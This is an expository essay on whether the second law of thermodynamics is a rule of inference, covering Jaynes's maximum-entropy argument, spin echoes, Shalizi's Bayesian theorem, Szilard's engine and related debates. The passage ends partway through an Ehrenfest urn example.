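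For ten molecules in a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is 1 in 1,024. With more molecules, the limit on the chance is severe even for amounts of heat too small to notice. O'Connor's *Jaynes on Entropy* repeats Jaynes's example of an engine that has its cold side at room temperature and delivers one microcalorie more work than the second law allows. That is 4.2 millionths of a joule, enough to lift a milligram by 43 centimetres. Dividing it by 300 kelvin gives an entropy drop of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ joules per kelvin, or about 10¹⁵ k. The chance of this happening is at most exp(−10¹⁵), a decimal point followed by some 440 trillion zeros. For an extra zeptojoule (10⁻²¹ joules), the drop is only 0.24 k, and the limit on the chance is 79 percent.

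Rearranged, the formula also shows that the limit loosens only slightly if the process is allowed to fail sometimes. A process that succeeds in a fraction f of its runs can lower entropy by at most k ln(1/f), which is 0.69 k for one that works half the time and 14 k for one that works once in a million runs. At room temperature, 14 k corresponds to about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of work, or about one seventy-trillionth of a microcalorie.

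### A vanished signal that comes back

In Hahn's spin echo, order returns on every run, in a sample that seems to have lost it.

In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) worked with liquids such as glycerine, whose hydrogen nuclei have spin. In a strong magnet, slightly more spins point along the field than against it, so the sample becomes a weak magnet. A short radio pulse tips this magnetisation by a quarter turn. It then circles the field direction about 30 million times a second and induces a voltage in a coil around the sample. The voltage soon dies away because the field is uneven and the spins drift out of step. In one recording, Hahn sent a second pulse 0.0005 seconds after the first. The voltage came back another 0.0005 seconds later, with the radio transmitter off.

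The arithmetic is simplest if the second pulse is a half turn, the version that Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010) analysed in *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*. If, just before this pulse, a fast spin is 70 degrees ahead of a spin turning at the average rate and a slow one is 40 degrees behind, the pulse leaves the fast spin 70 degrees behind and the slow one 40 degrees ahead. Each spin is still in the same part of the magnet, so it keeps its speed. After a second interval of the same length, the fast spin has gained 70 degrees and the slow one has lost 40, so both are level with the average spin. The same happens at every speed. Hahn's two pulses were equal quarter turns, which in an ideal sample bring back half the signal. He found that two equal pulses of a third of a turn would do best.

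The spins in the echo keep turning in the same direction throughout, though physicists often present the echo as a real case of reversing every molecule's velocity. In *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, Jeener (2023) objected to that presentation in a *Physics Today* article. Jeener wrote that Hahn had explained his result by the ordinary motion of independent spins in an uneven field, and that this explanation implies no violation of the second law.

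The echo is consistent with the volume argument. Suppose an ideal sample of N spins starts fully aligned. When the signal has gone, the sample is in the macrostate "no magnetisation", which includes nearly all of the 2ᴺ possible arrangements, while "fully aligned" is a single arrangement. No procedure can take all the unmagnetised arrangements to the aligned one. The second pulse works only on those that the first pulse and the free turning produce, in which each spin's angle matches the field strength at its position. If the spins had really settled into random directions, the chance of a full echo would be at most one in 2ᴺ.

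So the measured macrostate greatly overstates the range of microstates the sample might be in, which is why Jaynes's condition of complete thermal equilibrium excludes the interval between the pulses. The condition can be checked, because Hahn's method also measures how long the spins must be left alone before they meet it. Neighbouring molecules disturb the spins, and molecules drift into places where the field is different, so the longer the wait between the pulses, the smaller the echo. Hahn used this shrinkage to measure the relaxation times of the spins, which range from a few microseconds to several orders of magnitude longer. After a wait many times longer than these, the echo is gone and the condition holds.

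Another way to deal with the echo is to change the variables that define the macrostate. According to *Information in statistical physics*, only the entropy associated with the magnetisation rises and falls back, while the entropy of the full state is zero throughout. In the meantime, the order is a correlation between each spin's direction and its local field. Anastopoulos and Savvidou therefore include the molecules' positions in the macrostate. The entropy of this macrostate stays constant while the spins fall out of step and come back into step. It rises only through the disturbances that weaken the echo, and the weakening measures the rise. With this choice, the echo is not an exception to the law. The drawback is that the macrostate includes details a coil does not detect, although the second pulse uses them.

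The echo is more awkward for coarse-graining, which treats the blurred distribution as the true equilibrium on the grounds that no experiment can distinguish it from the exact one. John Blatt, and later Ridderbos and Redhead in *The Spin-Echo Experiments and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1998), answered that the second pulse does distinguish them. Ridderbos and Redhead modelled the experiment and found that the blurred distribution leads to false predictions. Frigg's survey, *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, also gives the reply that equilibrium is a large-scale notion, so the blurred distribution is the right one whatever the individual particles are doing. *Hamiltonian Heat Baths, Coarse-Graining and Irreversibility* (2025) still lists the problem among the faults of coarse-grained entropy, which never falls, so a system that returns exactly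 to its initial state ends up with a different entropy from the one it started with.

### Muscles as a test

In 1989 Jaynes applied his inequality to muscle. Kelvin's formula for the maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the hot side and T₂ is the temperature of the cold side. A 1983 biology textbook gave the efficiency of muscle as 70 percent. With blood at 310 kelvin as the cold side, this would require a hot side at 1,033 kelvin, which no cell could survive. Jaynes presented this as an old mystery that his version of the law would clear up.

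Muscles get their energy from ATP, a molecule that releases 0.43 electronvolts of heat when water splits it. The source is n ATP molecules with total energy E = 0.43n electronvolts, and the sink is the blood, at temperature T = 310 kelvin. The muscle fibre ends in the state it started in, so only the volumes of the source and the sink matter.

Jaynes assumed that each molecule's energy goes into a single vibration. For n vibrations, the phase-space volume is proportional to Eⁿ. If the muscle leaves a fraction x of the energy in the source, the source's entropy changes by nk ln x, which is negative. The blood takes up heat Q, and its entropy rises by Q/T. The total must not fall, so Q is at least −nkT ln x. The work is the energy taken out minus this heat, so

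work/E ≤ 1 − x + r ln x, with r = nkT/E = kT/(0.43 eV) = 0.062.

The right-hand side is greatest when x = r, which gives

efficiency = 1 − r + r ln r = 76.5 percent.

About 6 percent of the energy stays in the vibrations, and 17 percent warms the blood. If each molecule's energy spread over two vibrations before the muscle used it, r would double and the limit would fall to 62 percent. With ten vibrations, the limit would be 8 percent. Jaynes concluded that the energy must stay in one vibration, and suggested that this was the bending of the small bridges of myosin, the protein that pulls on the fibre. The effective temperature of the source is about 5,000 kelvin, close to that of the sun's surface. He admitted that the near agreement with 70 percent was probably an accident, because the measurements were so uncertain.

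The example does not need a new form of the law. Jaynes checked his formula against an ordinary calculation, in which ideal engines draw heat from a small hot body until it has cooled to 310 kelvin, and got the same expression. He took this as confirmation, but it also means that the old law gives 76.5 percent if we assume the hot spots exist. He argued that the old law assumes slow operation, and that in a slow muscle the energy would leak away. But Clausius's limit applies at any speed, and slow operation is needed only to reach it.

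More basically, a muscle is not a heat engine, so Kelvin's formula never applied to it. The same inequality gives the usual limit for a chemical process in surroundings at temperature T. If the chemicals' entropy changes by ΔS and the surroundings receive heat Q, then ΔS + Q/T can't be negative. The work is the heat of reaction minus Q, so it is at most the heat of reaction plus TΔS, which is the drop in *free energy*. For ATP under the conditions in a cell, textbook values of this drop are roughly 0.5 to 0.6 electronvolts per molecule, more than the heat of reaction. A muscle that turned 70 percent of 0.43 electronvolts into work would be producing about half of the maximum. Whole muscles are less efficient. A cyclist turns roughly a fifth to a quarter of the energy from food into work, though that figure includes losses in making the ATP.

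Jaynes thought free energies were meaningless inside a cell, because a cell may contain fewer than 20 molecules of some kinds and its reactions finish before heat and molecules can spread out. These facts give reason to doubt that the inside of the cell is in equilibrium at each moment of a contraction. But the free-energy limit depends only on the states at the start and end of the contraction and on the temperature of the surroundings.

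Even in Jaynes's picture, the maximum efficiency can be higher than 76.5 percent. The volume Eⁿ includes every way of dividing the total energy among the n vibrations, including very uneven ones, as if the source were a body at 5,000 kelvin. If every ATP molecule delivers exactly 0.43 electronvolts to its own vibration, the region the source can occupy is far smaller and the limit is higher. The same paper gives a formula for a lever-like mechanism that catches the energy before it spreads and loses only kT/2, which is 3 percent here. So we can't tell from an efficiency of 70 percent how many vibrations share the energy.

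### Jaynes's concession and his conclusion

Jaynes conceded in 1989 that the inequality cannot be deduced from the laws of physics alone. One can calculate the volume W₁ of the starting macrostate without the equations of motion, but those equations determine where each microstate goes. An experimenter's way of preparing the macrostate might reach only a tiny part of its region, with volume W′. The process could then work every time even if the final macrostate's volume is less than W₁, as long as it is at least W′. The spin echo is an example. Conversely, a process that the inequality allows may be impossible because the motion conserves some quantity, as it does for molecules that never collide.

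Jaynes concluded from this that the second law is "only a rule for conducting human inference". On his view, it gives the best prediction available to someone who knows certain variables, and a failed prediction reveals something new about the system. In a later passage, which the essay *Entropy and Temperature* quotes, he would not even call a decrease in entropy improbable. He said only that nobody can produce one reproducibly by manipulating the variables they have chosen, so a Mr B might still do it by controlling a variable that Mr A has overlooked.

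The concession is right, but the conclusion goes too far. Suppose the laws of motion included a friction that slowed every molecule and made its energy vanish, so that volumes in phase space shrank. Every gas would then come to rest from every starting microstate, and its entropy would fall on every run. Using the same rules of reasoning we use now, we would correctly predict the fall. In our world, Liouville's theorem forbids such a fall. The theorem is a fact about mechanics, and Jaynes himself called it the reason for the second law. Caticha calls the law "somewhat tautological" when it is stated for reproducible processes, but it is a tautology only given Liouville's theorem.

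Liouville's theorem alone may not be enough to prove the second law. *Maxwell demons in phase space* holds that no complete proof from microscopic dynamics exists. Its argument against drawing work from a single heat source also relies on the volume of phase space enclosed by a system's energy surface staying the same when someone changes the system slowly. That volume can change if the motion doesn't explore the whole surface.

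The inferential step in Jaynes's argument is to treat all of W₁ as the range of possible starting points because we know of nothing narrower. But whether an apparatus actually covers that range does not depend on what anyone knows. The spins, for example, will produce an echo even if the physicist does not know about the first pulse.

Ordinary gases don't cover the range either. A gas that has just expanded from half of its box has hidden order, like the spins between the two pulses. A radio pulse can exploit that order in the spins, but nobody has a way to exploit it in a gas.

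## What an observer should believe after a second measurement

Jaynes's proof follows one distribution from an initial equilibrium to a final one, with no measurements in between. In practice, an experimenter takes many readings and learns a little more about the microstate from each. If entropy is her missing information, she needs a rule for using a new reading. Bayesians usually recommend *conditioning*, which means updating each probability by Bayes's rule. For an isolated gas, conditioning makes the entropy fall.

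### Shalizi's theorem

Cosma Shalizi (2004) proved this from three assumptions in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*. The first is that the laws of motion are invertible, so no two microstates ever turn into the same one. The second is that the observer conditions on every measurement. The third is that the thermodynamic entropy of the gas is her uncertainty about its microstate, measured by the Gibbs entropy of her distribution.

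Suppose her entropy is S₀ at the start. She carries her distribution forward by the laws of motion, which keeps her predictions up to date without telling her anything new. By Liouville's theorem, the evolved distribution p(x) still has entropy S₀. (For a finite list of states, invertibility is enough, because the probabilities merely change places.) She then measures some large-scale quantity. The reading m has probability P(m), and it leaves her with the distribution p(x|m), whose entropy is S(m). The distributions p(x|m), weighted by P(m), add up to p(x), so the average fall in her entropy is

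S₀ − Σ P(m) S(m) = k Σ P(m) Σ p(x|m) ln[p(x|m)/p(x)].

On the right, the outer sum runs over readings and the inner sum over microstates. The inner sum is a *relative entropy*, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, which follows from the inequality used earlier to show that the MaxEnt solution is a maximum (ln x ≤ x − 1). So her entropy falls on average, unless the reading is independent of the microstate.

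A single reading can still raise the observer's entropy. Suppose she gives probability 0.9 to one microstate in macrostate A and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 1,000 microstates in macrostate B. Her entropy is 1.47 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, or k ln 2 in thermodynamic units. If she then finds the system in B, her entropy rises to 9.97 bits. But this happens only one time in ten, and otherwise her entropy drops to zero, so her average entropy after the reading is 1.0 bits. This example contradicts Shalizi's claim that noise-free readings lower the entropy every time, though the claim does hold when the distribution is uniform over the microstates it allows.

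The theorem requires no chaos, mixing or equilibrium. When the motion is chaotic, repeated readings can drive the entropy down without limit. Suppose a point moves under a map that, at each step, stretches the unit square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on top of the left. An observer who records only whether the point is in the left or the right half learns one more binary digit of its original horizontal position each time. Each record halves the area where the point may lie, so the entropy falls by k ln 2 per step. But measuring a conserved quantity again, such as the energy of an isolated gas, tells the observer nothing new.

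For a mole of gas, the reading lowers the entropy only slightly. A six-digit reading can take a million values, so it removes at most about 20 bits on average, or 1.9 × 10⁻²² joules per kelvin. A gas that has expanded freely to twice its volume should have gained 5.76 joules per kelvin, which is one bit per molecule, or 6 × 10²³ bits. That gain was missing before the observer took any reading, and its absence is a far bigger problem for the inferential view than the small fall.

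### Sixteen microstates

A toy system with 16 microstates, 4 in macrostate A and 12 in macrostate B, illustrates the choice. The observer first finds the system in A, so she gives each of A's 4 microstates probability 1/4, and her entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The dynamics then map the microstates one to one, taking three of these four to microstates in B and one to a microstate in A. She measures again and finds the system in B.

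| How she uses the readings | Microstates she allows | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first reading only | 4 | 2.00 |
| Conditions on the second reading | 3 | 1.58 |
| Maximises entropy afresh, from the second reading alone | 12 | 3.58 |
| Maximises entropy with both readings | 3 | 1.58 |

The second reading had a 1/4 chance of being A, in which case she would have known the microstate exactly. So conditioning on the reading leaves her with 1.19 bits of uncertainty on average, 0.81 less than before.

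Only fresh maximisation makes entropy rise. It corresponds to the step in Jaynes's proof where he replaces the evolved distribution with the canonical one. In the toy system, it puts three quarters of the probability on nine microstates that the system cannot be in, given where it started.

Shalizi showed that entropy can't increase even if the observer uses MaxEnt consistently instead of conditioning. The two readings restrict the distribution at different times, so he rewrote the second as a constraint on the initial state. "The system is now in B" becomes "it started in a microstate that the dynamics carry into B". Distributions that fit both readings are a subset of those that fit the first alone, so their maximum entropy can't be higher. The dynamics leave entropy unchanged, so the final entropy is at most S₀. Shalizi saw no reason to allow a present quantity as a constraint but not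 this rewritten one, especially since Jaynes insisted on including a sample's history when he discussed spin echoes.

The result is a little softer for Jaynes's proof, because the later value there is a predicted average, not a fresh reading. The observer's original distribution predicts B with probability 3/4. If her later constraint is only that B has probability 3/4, her distribution already satisfies it, so using both constraints keeps the entropy at 2 bits. The rise in Jaynes's proof still comes entirely from leaving out the first reading.

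### Whether she may forget the first reading

Shalizi argues that forgetting is incoherent, meaning that someone could exploit it in a series of bets. In the toy system, an observer who has maximised entropy afresh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the microstate is one of the nine unreachable ones. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the microstate is one of those nine. Anyone who remembers the first reading, which is still in her notebook, can sell her the ticket without risk.

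The natural defence of maximising entropy afresh is that old data may stop being useful, which depends on the later dynamics. Suppose the next step sends all three possible microstates back to A. An observer who conditioned on the old data will predict the return with certainty. One who maximised afresh will give it a probability of at most 1/3, because only four microstates lead to A. A mole of air, however, satisfies Myrvold's Lethean postulate, so the two observers would make the same predictions about anything they could measure.

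But that postulate is an assumption about matter, not a rule of reasoning. Shalizi grants that a hurried observer might sensibly drop old data because tracking the exact distribution takes too much computation. Whether this shortcut is valid depends on properties of the dynamics such as mixing, and the inferential approach had been attractive partly because it avoided such questions. Shalizi also notes the odd consequence that if entropy is whatever a person with limited computing power can't work out, a faster computer could lower a gas's entropy without touching the gas.

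Jaynes argued that if a large-scale phenomenon happens the same way each time, any microscopic details that differed between runs are irrelevant to it. Caticha (2012) quotes this test with approval in *Entropic Inference*. It is a good working rule, and an experimenter can apply it without proving a theorem about mixing. For the expanded gas, it justifies ignoring the molecules' exact starting positions. It doesn't by itself justify ignoring that the gas began in the left half, because the experimenter put it there on every run. To ignore that, she needs the Lethean postulate.

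Shalizi also considered giving up invertible dynamics, but this would mean abandoning ordinary mechanics, and the entropy produced by the new dynamics would have to exceed the information the observer gained by measuring. Otherwise, he wrote, "watching a pot closely enough will keep it from boiling". He prefers to deny that thermodynamic entropy measures an observer's uncertainty.

### Unknown forces and the Bayesian second law

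An observer's entropy can rise even under invertible mechanics if she doesn't know exactly which forces are acting. Parker made this point about the second step of Jaynes's proof. In the toy system, suppose a stray field has one of two equally likely strengths. Each strength carries three of the original four microstates into B and one into A, and the two sets of destinations don't overlap. When she sees B, six microstates are possible, and her entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, up from 2.

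The theorem still holds if the field counts as part of the system. At first the observer was uncertain about both the microstate and the field, which made eight possibilities, or 3 bits. After the reading there are six, or 2.58 bits. Her uncertainty about the microstate alone rose because the field affected the microstate and she did not know the field.

*The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) presents a version of the second law for an experimenter who can't track a system's surroundings. The system interacts with them, so from her point of view it moves at random. She starts with a probability distribution ρ₀ over the system's states, which evolves to ρ_τ. She then measures the system, gets the result m, and uses Bayes's rule to revise both her final distribution and her initial one. The revised initial distribution is her best account of how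 the system started, given m.

Their law uses the *cross entropy* of two distributions,

H(p, q) = −∫ p(x) log q(x) dx.

This is the average surprise, on learning the microstate, of someone who believes q when the right distribution is p. Here p is the revised distribution and q is the unrevised one. The other ingredient is a generalised heat 𝒬. For a move from x to x′, it is the logarithm of the probability of that move divided by the probability of the reverse move, with all velocities reversed and the experimenter's manipulations run backwards. In ordinary conditions, if one follows the whole path and not only its endpoints, this is the heat given to the surroundings divided by kT. The Bayesian second law is then

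ΔH + ⟨𝒬⟩ ≥ 0,

where ΔH is the cross entropy at the end minus that at the start, and the average is over runs that gave the result m.

The proof again uses relative entropy. We compare the probability that the system starts at x and ends at x′ with the probability of the same pair when the experiment runs in reverse from the final distribution, both conditioned on m. The factor containing m is the same in both, so it cancels from their ratio, leaving ρ₀(x) times the forward probability of the move, divided by ρ_τ(x′) times the reverse probability. The average logarithm of this ratio is a relative entropy, so it can't be negative, and it equals ΔH + ⟨𝒬⟩.

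In the original 16-state example, every move is as likely as its reverse, so 𝒬 is zero. Someone who never heard about the second reading would be surprised by 2 bits on learning the microstate, whether at the start or at the end. The cross entropy therefore doesn't change, although the second reading has lowered the observer's own entropy to 1.58 bits. With the unknown field, the unrevised distribution covers eight microstates at the end, so the surprise is 3 bits and the cross entropy rises by 1 bit.

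Bartolotta and colleagues also found that if the observer starts with equal probabilities over one macrostate and exchanges no heat, her entropy after the measurement can be at most log(1/P(m)) below its starting value. This limit is the surprise of the result m, so her entropy can fall a lot only when the result is unlikely. Finding B had a probability of 3/4, which limits the fall to log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, and her entropy fell by exactly that much, from 2 to 1.58. Finding A had a probability of 1/4, which permits the full 2-bit fall to zero.

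Shalizi's fall in entropy still occurs, but this result makes it part of a law. The cross entropy that never decreases can be computed only after the measurement, so it isn't a property of the system as it evolves. Bartolotta and colleagues make this point themselves. They also caution that their basic inequality is about information and becomes thermodynamics only where heat and temperature have their usual meaning. They assume an ideal measurement and leave the measuring device out of the calculation.

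### Szilard's engine and the observer's own record

The device matters because information about a system can do work. In Szilard's one-molecule engine, a heat bath keeps the temperature at T while the molecule pushes the partition towards the empty side. As the volume open to the molecule grows from V/2 to V, the molecule does work

∫ (kT/V′) dV′ = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, this energy is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It comes from the bath, whose entropy falls by k ln 2, and the box returns to its initial state, so one bit of information has allowed a small violation of the second law.

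Counting the record of which side the molecule was on restores the entropy balance. To use the engine again, its operator must reset the memory with a single procedure that turns both "left" and "right" into "blank". This halves the region of phase space that the memory can occupy. By the volume argument for reproducible processes, the surroundings must then spread into a region at least twice as large, so they gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. If they are at 300 kelvin, they receive at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which is no less than the work the engine produced. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this minimum for the heat released by erasure in 1961.

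*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the same accounting to a glass of hot water. Suppose the water has four possible states, and a demon's memory has four states that match them one to one. The memory and the water each have 2 bits of entropy, but together they have only four possible combinations, so their joint entropy is also 2 bits. The difference between the 4 bits they have when counted separately and the 2 bits they have together is their *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The demon can then use its memory to steer the water into a single state. The four combinations remain distinct, as Liouville's theorem requires, so the demon's memory still has 2 bits of entropy although the water now has none.

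Yudkowsky concluded that water is colder in a genuine thermodynamic sense once someone has fully located its molecules, because that person could extract electricity from it and leave ice. He called the second law "essentially Bayesian in nature". But his argument relies on a physical premise, Liouville's theorem, which stops Maxwell's demon from doing the same without a memory that matches the state of the molecules. The person would also need a machine that can act on individual molecules, and a thermometer in the glass would read the same whatever they knew.

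Yudkowsky also wrote that whether observing or erasing requires the thermodynamic work is "a matter of words and perspective". This is right over a full cycle, since the total is the same, but not for a single observation. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague, argued that a device with a blank memory can in principle take a reading without giving off heat, and has to give off heat only when it resets. So Yudkowsky's claim that no system can gain information about another without thermodynamic work is too strong, unless the blank memory itself counts as a stock of low entropy.

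In the 16-state example, a bystander who doesn't see the second reading has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the record. Given the record, the bystander still has an average of 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the microstate, so the total is 2 bits, the same as at the start. When the observer's record is counted as part of the system, the average fall in entropy in Shalizi's theorem therefore disappears and the total stays constant.

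The entropy doesn't rise, however. It does rise in another of Yudkowsky's examples, a simple refrigerator, because the observer stops keeping track. The refrigerator's warm side ends in one of four states, which is 2 bits of entropy. Working out which four is too much work for her, so she records only that the state is one of seven and ends with 2.8 bits. The same kind of forgetting raised the toy system's entropy to 3.58 bits.

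### The case for maximum entropy as a rule of reasoning

If MaxEnt were a compulsory rule of reasoning, one might accept the forgetting as part of it. The most ambitious argument that it is compulsory is a theorem John Shore and Rodney Johnson published in 1980. They considered rules that take a starting distribution and some constraints and return a new distribution. They required the answer to be unique and not to depend on the choice of coordinates. They also required that independent facts about two independent systems give the same answer whether one treats the systems separately or together, and made a similar demand for separate subsets of one system's states. They concluded that only a rule equivalent to maximising entropy relative to the starting distribution meets all these requirements.

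The requirement about independent systems does much of the work. Take again the two atoms that each have probability 1/4 of being in the upper state, and look for the joint distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This is another reasonable-looking way to spread probability out. If a is the probability that both atoms are up, the sum is

a² + 2(1/4 − a)² + (1/2 + a)²,

which is smallest at a = 0. So under this rule the atoms are never both up, whereas MaxEnt treats them as independent and gives a = 1/16.

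Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that such proofs assume too much. It is reasonable to require the separate and joint treatments to agree when the systems are known to be independent. Shore and Johnson's requirement goes further, because it makes a person who knows nothing about a link reason as if there were none. The weaker requirement alone allows a family of rules based on the entropies that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. The family includes the sum-of-squares rule, because its entropy, −ln Σ p², adds up correctly for independent systems.

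Caticha's version of the requirement is only that the rule preserve a prior belief in independence until contrary information arrives. This is easier to accept, but it raises the question of where the prior belief came from. For gases, physicists are justified in holding that belief because they have good evidence that distant molecules hardly affect each other.

### Friedman and Shimony against the rule

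In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony pointed out a conflict between MaxEnt and conditioning. A three-sided die illustrates it. Someone who knows only that the faces are 1, 2 and 3 gives each a probability of 1/3. If she then learns that the expected score is 2.5, MaxEnt gives the faces probabilities 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If she learns instead that it is 1.5, the probabilities of faces 1 and 3 swap, and face 2 again has 0.268. In general, face 2 gets the probability 1/(x + 1 + 1/x), where x is a positive number that depends on the expected score. Since x + 1/x is at least 2, this probability is at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 only when the expected score is 2.

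If a person updates by conditioning, her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Learning that the expected score is anything other than 2 would lower her probability for face 2, so she can hold 1/3 now only if she is already certain that the expected score will be 2. In *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, Friedman (1973) writes that, for energy levels, she must be certain beforehand that the temperature is infinite.

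In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* (1972), Tribus and Motroni saw no inconsistency, arguing that "the expected score is 2" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" have the same entropy because they are the same statement. Friedman answered that this assumes the rule in dispute, since someone who makes the first statement has evidence about the die and someone who makes the second has none. Gage and Hestenes argued that the equal probabilities already imply an expected score of 2. Friedman agreed, but said that 2 is only her current estimate, and that if she were certain it would never change, no evidence could move it. He also tried a looser version in which she learns only that the expected score lies in some interval. This doesn't help, because MaxEnt then selects the point of the interval nearest to 2. In *Comment on the Interpretation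 of Inductive Probabilities* (1973), Shimony rejected a defence by the physicist Arthur Hobson.

Jaynes replied in his 1978 review, *Where do we stand on maximum entropy?*, that "the expected score is 2.5" describes a probability distribution, not an event like a throw of the die. It can therefore serve as a constraint in MaxEnt but can't go into Bayes's rule. An observed average is an event, so it belongs in Bayes's rule. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) make the same distinction in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, where observations enter through the likelihood and expected values restrict the prior.

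This removes the contradiction but creates a problem for the second law. A pressure reading is an event, so by Jaynes's own distinction, an observer who reads the gauge a second time should condition on what she sees. Shalizi's theorem then applies to her.

The two methods converge for large numbers. Suppose someone throws a fair three-sided die n times and reports only that the average was 2.5. Conditioning on this report gives a probability that any particular throw was a 2 of 0.5 for two throws, 0.30 for four, and 0.276 for twenty. As n grows, the probability approaches 0.268, the MaxEnt value. In his online notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi takes this as the real reason MaxEnt works in statistical mechanics, where it is a shortcut to an ordinary probability calculation with an enormous number of particles.

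The shortcut depends on the same assumptions as the calculation it replaces. If the die may be loaded, and she considers every possible loading equally likely beforehand, then after a long run with an average of 2.5 she assigns a probability of 0.25 to a 2 on the next throw. Friedman had made the related point that results strongly favouring some states should make one expect more of the same, so a person who is unsure of the probabilities can't treat the trials as independent.

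### Averages and expected values

To use MaxEnt on data, people normally set the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, found Jaynes's argument for this unsatisfactory and showed that whether MaxEnt conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the choice of constraint rule. In the extreme case of a single throw of the die that shows a 6, the average is 6. The only distribution with an expected score of 6 puts all its probability on that face, so one throw would make the observer certain that every later throw will also show a 6.

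Shalizi gives an example from random graphs, which are networks with randomly placed links. Models of these graphs often make two kinds of network likely, with the expected value halfway between them. Fitting such a model so that its expected value matches one observed network may give a model that would almost never generate that network.

Caticha accepts that replacing expected values with averages is an error, and blames the user. He proposes to fix only the form of the distribution by MaxEnt, with a free multiplier λ, and to estimate λ from the data by Bayes's rule. The most probable λ then satisfies

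expected value = average − (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ,

where p(λ) is her prior for λ and n is the number of observations. After the single 3, with a bell curve of width 1 around zero as the prior, the expected score comes out at 2.39. With many throws the last term fades, and the usual rule becomes a good approximation. For a gas, the expected energy plays the same role. Caticha says physicists never actually know its value, but they do know that it is the relevant quantity for thermal equilibrium, and a thermometer supplies the multiplier.

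He applies a similar distinction to ignorance, which he thinks Friedman and Shimony misunderstood. A person who has no idea which quantities matter should use equal probabilities, but one who knows that the expected score matters, without knowing its value, has no reason to hold 1/3 for face 2. This answers the original paradox, since she no longer starts from 1/3. But learning that the expected score matters will still always lower a person's probability for face 2, and a strict Bayesian would ask why she didn't allow for that at the outset.

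Writers also disagree about how far the modern form of the rule agrees with Bayes. Caticha holds that it includes conditioning as a special case. In the notebook, Shalizi rejects the claim that the two are always compatible, citing the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. One difficulty is that, unlike two observations, an expected value and an observation can lead to different probabilities depending on which she learns first. Suppose she learns that the expected score is 2.5 and then that the next throw won't be a 1. Her probability for a 2 becomes 0.30. In the opposite order, it becomes 0.50. In the first order, the news about the throw raises the expected score to 2.70, so the original constraint no longer holds.

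However, Caticha is right about observed events. His rule starts from a distribution q and selects the p that maximises −Σ p ln(p/q). If the observer learns that the system is in B, the result is q restricted to B and rescaled, as Bayes's rule gives. In the toy system, q covers the four evolved microstates, and restricting it to B leaves the observer with three of them and an entropy of 1.58 bits.

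To reach 3.58 bits with this rule, she would have to discard q and start again from equal probabilities on all sixteen microstates. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, presented MaxEnt as a way to decide what to believe before the data arrive, which does not justify starting again each time new data come in. One of Caticha's own design criteria is to keep what one has learned until new information makes it obsolete. Finding the toy system in B does not make the earlier reading obsolete, because the next step may take the system straight back to A. For a mole of air, the best reason to drop the earlier reading is that nobody has ever seen the air go back into half of its box.

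## Why the same reasoning gives the wrong past

An observer who forgets that a gas began in half of its box can still predict what it will do next, but her *retrodictions*, or inferences about the past, go wrong. Suppose a mole of gas spread out from the left half of its box an hour ago, and she knows only its present energy and volume. If she uses the laws of mechanics to evolve her canonical distribution back an hour, she infers that the gas already filled the box then, and she assigns almost no probability to the true history.

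Jaynes's short proof fails in the same way when applied to the past. Its mathematical steps hold in both directions of time, so they also imply that the measured entropy was at least as high an hour ago as it is now, S_e(−t) ≥ S_e(0). In fact it was 5.76 joules per kelvin lower. The proof assumes that the evolved distribution gives the right measured quantities at the earlier or later time. Experiments support this assumption for later times and refute it for earlier ones. Nothing in mechanics or the rules of probability accounts for the difference.

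### Half-melted ice

A glass of half-melted ice stands in a warm, sealed room. For every microstate the room could be in, there is another with the same positions and all the velocities reversed. Both belong to the same macrostate, because the amount of ice and the temperatures don't depend on which way the molecules are moving. If the ice in one microstate will be gone in an hour, then its reversed partner had no ice an hour ago. Reversing velocities doesn't change volumes in phase space, so the microstates in which the ice will be gone in an hour fill the same share of the macrostate as those in which there was no ice an hour ago.

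Anyone who treats the microstates as equally likely must therefore be as sure that the ice came from lukewarm water as that it will become lukewarm water. The maximum entropy rule doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the canonical distribution depends only on energy, which is the same for a microstate and its time-reversed partner. According to *A Note on Boltzmann Brains* (2015), the most likely path from a higher-entropy state to a lower one is the mirror image of ordinary decay. By this reasoning, the water would have frozen bit by bit while giving heat to the warmer room.

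### A hundred balls in two urns

Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest invented a model in 1907 in which this can be worked out exactly. Their original version, which Uffink describes, has fleas jumping between two dogs. In the urn version, 100 balls lie in two urns, and at each step someone picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn. The macrostate is the number n of balls in the left urn, and its Boltzmann entropy is k times the logarithm of C(100, n), the number of ways to choose n balls out of 100.

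Suppose n is now 70. The next ball comes from the left urn with probability 0.7, which leaves 69, and from the right with probability 0.3, which makes 71. The expected number one step later is

0.7 × 69 + 0.3 × 71 = 69.6.

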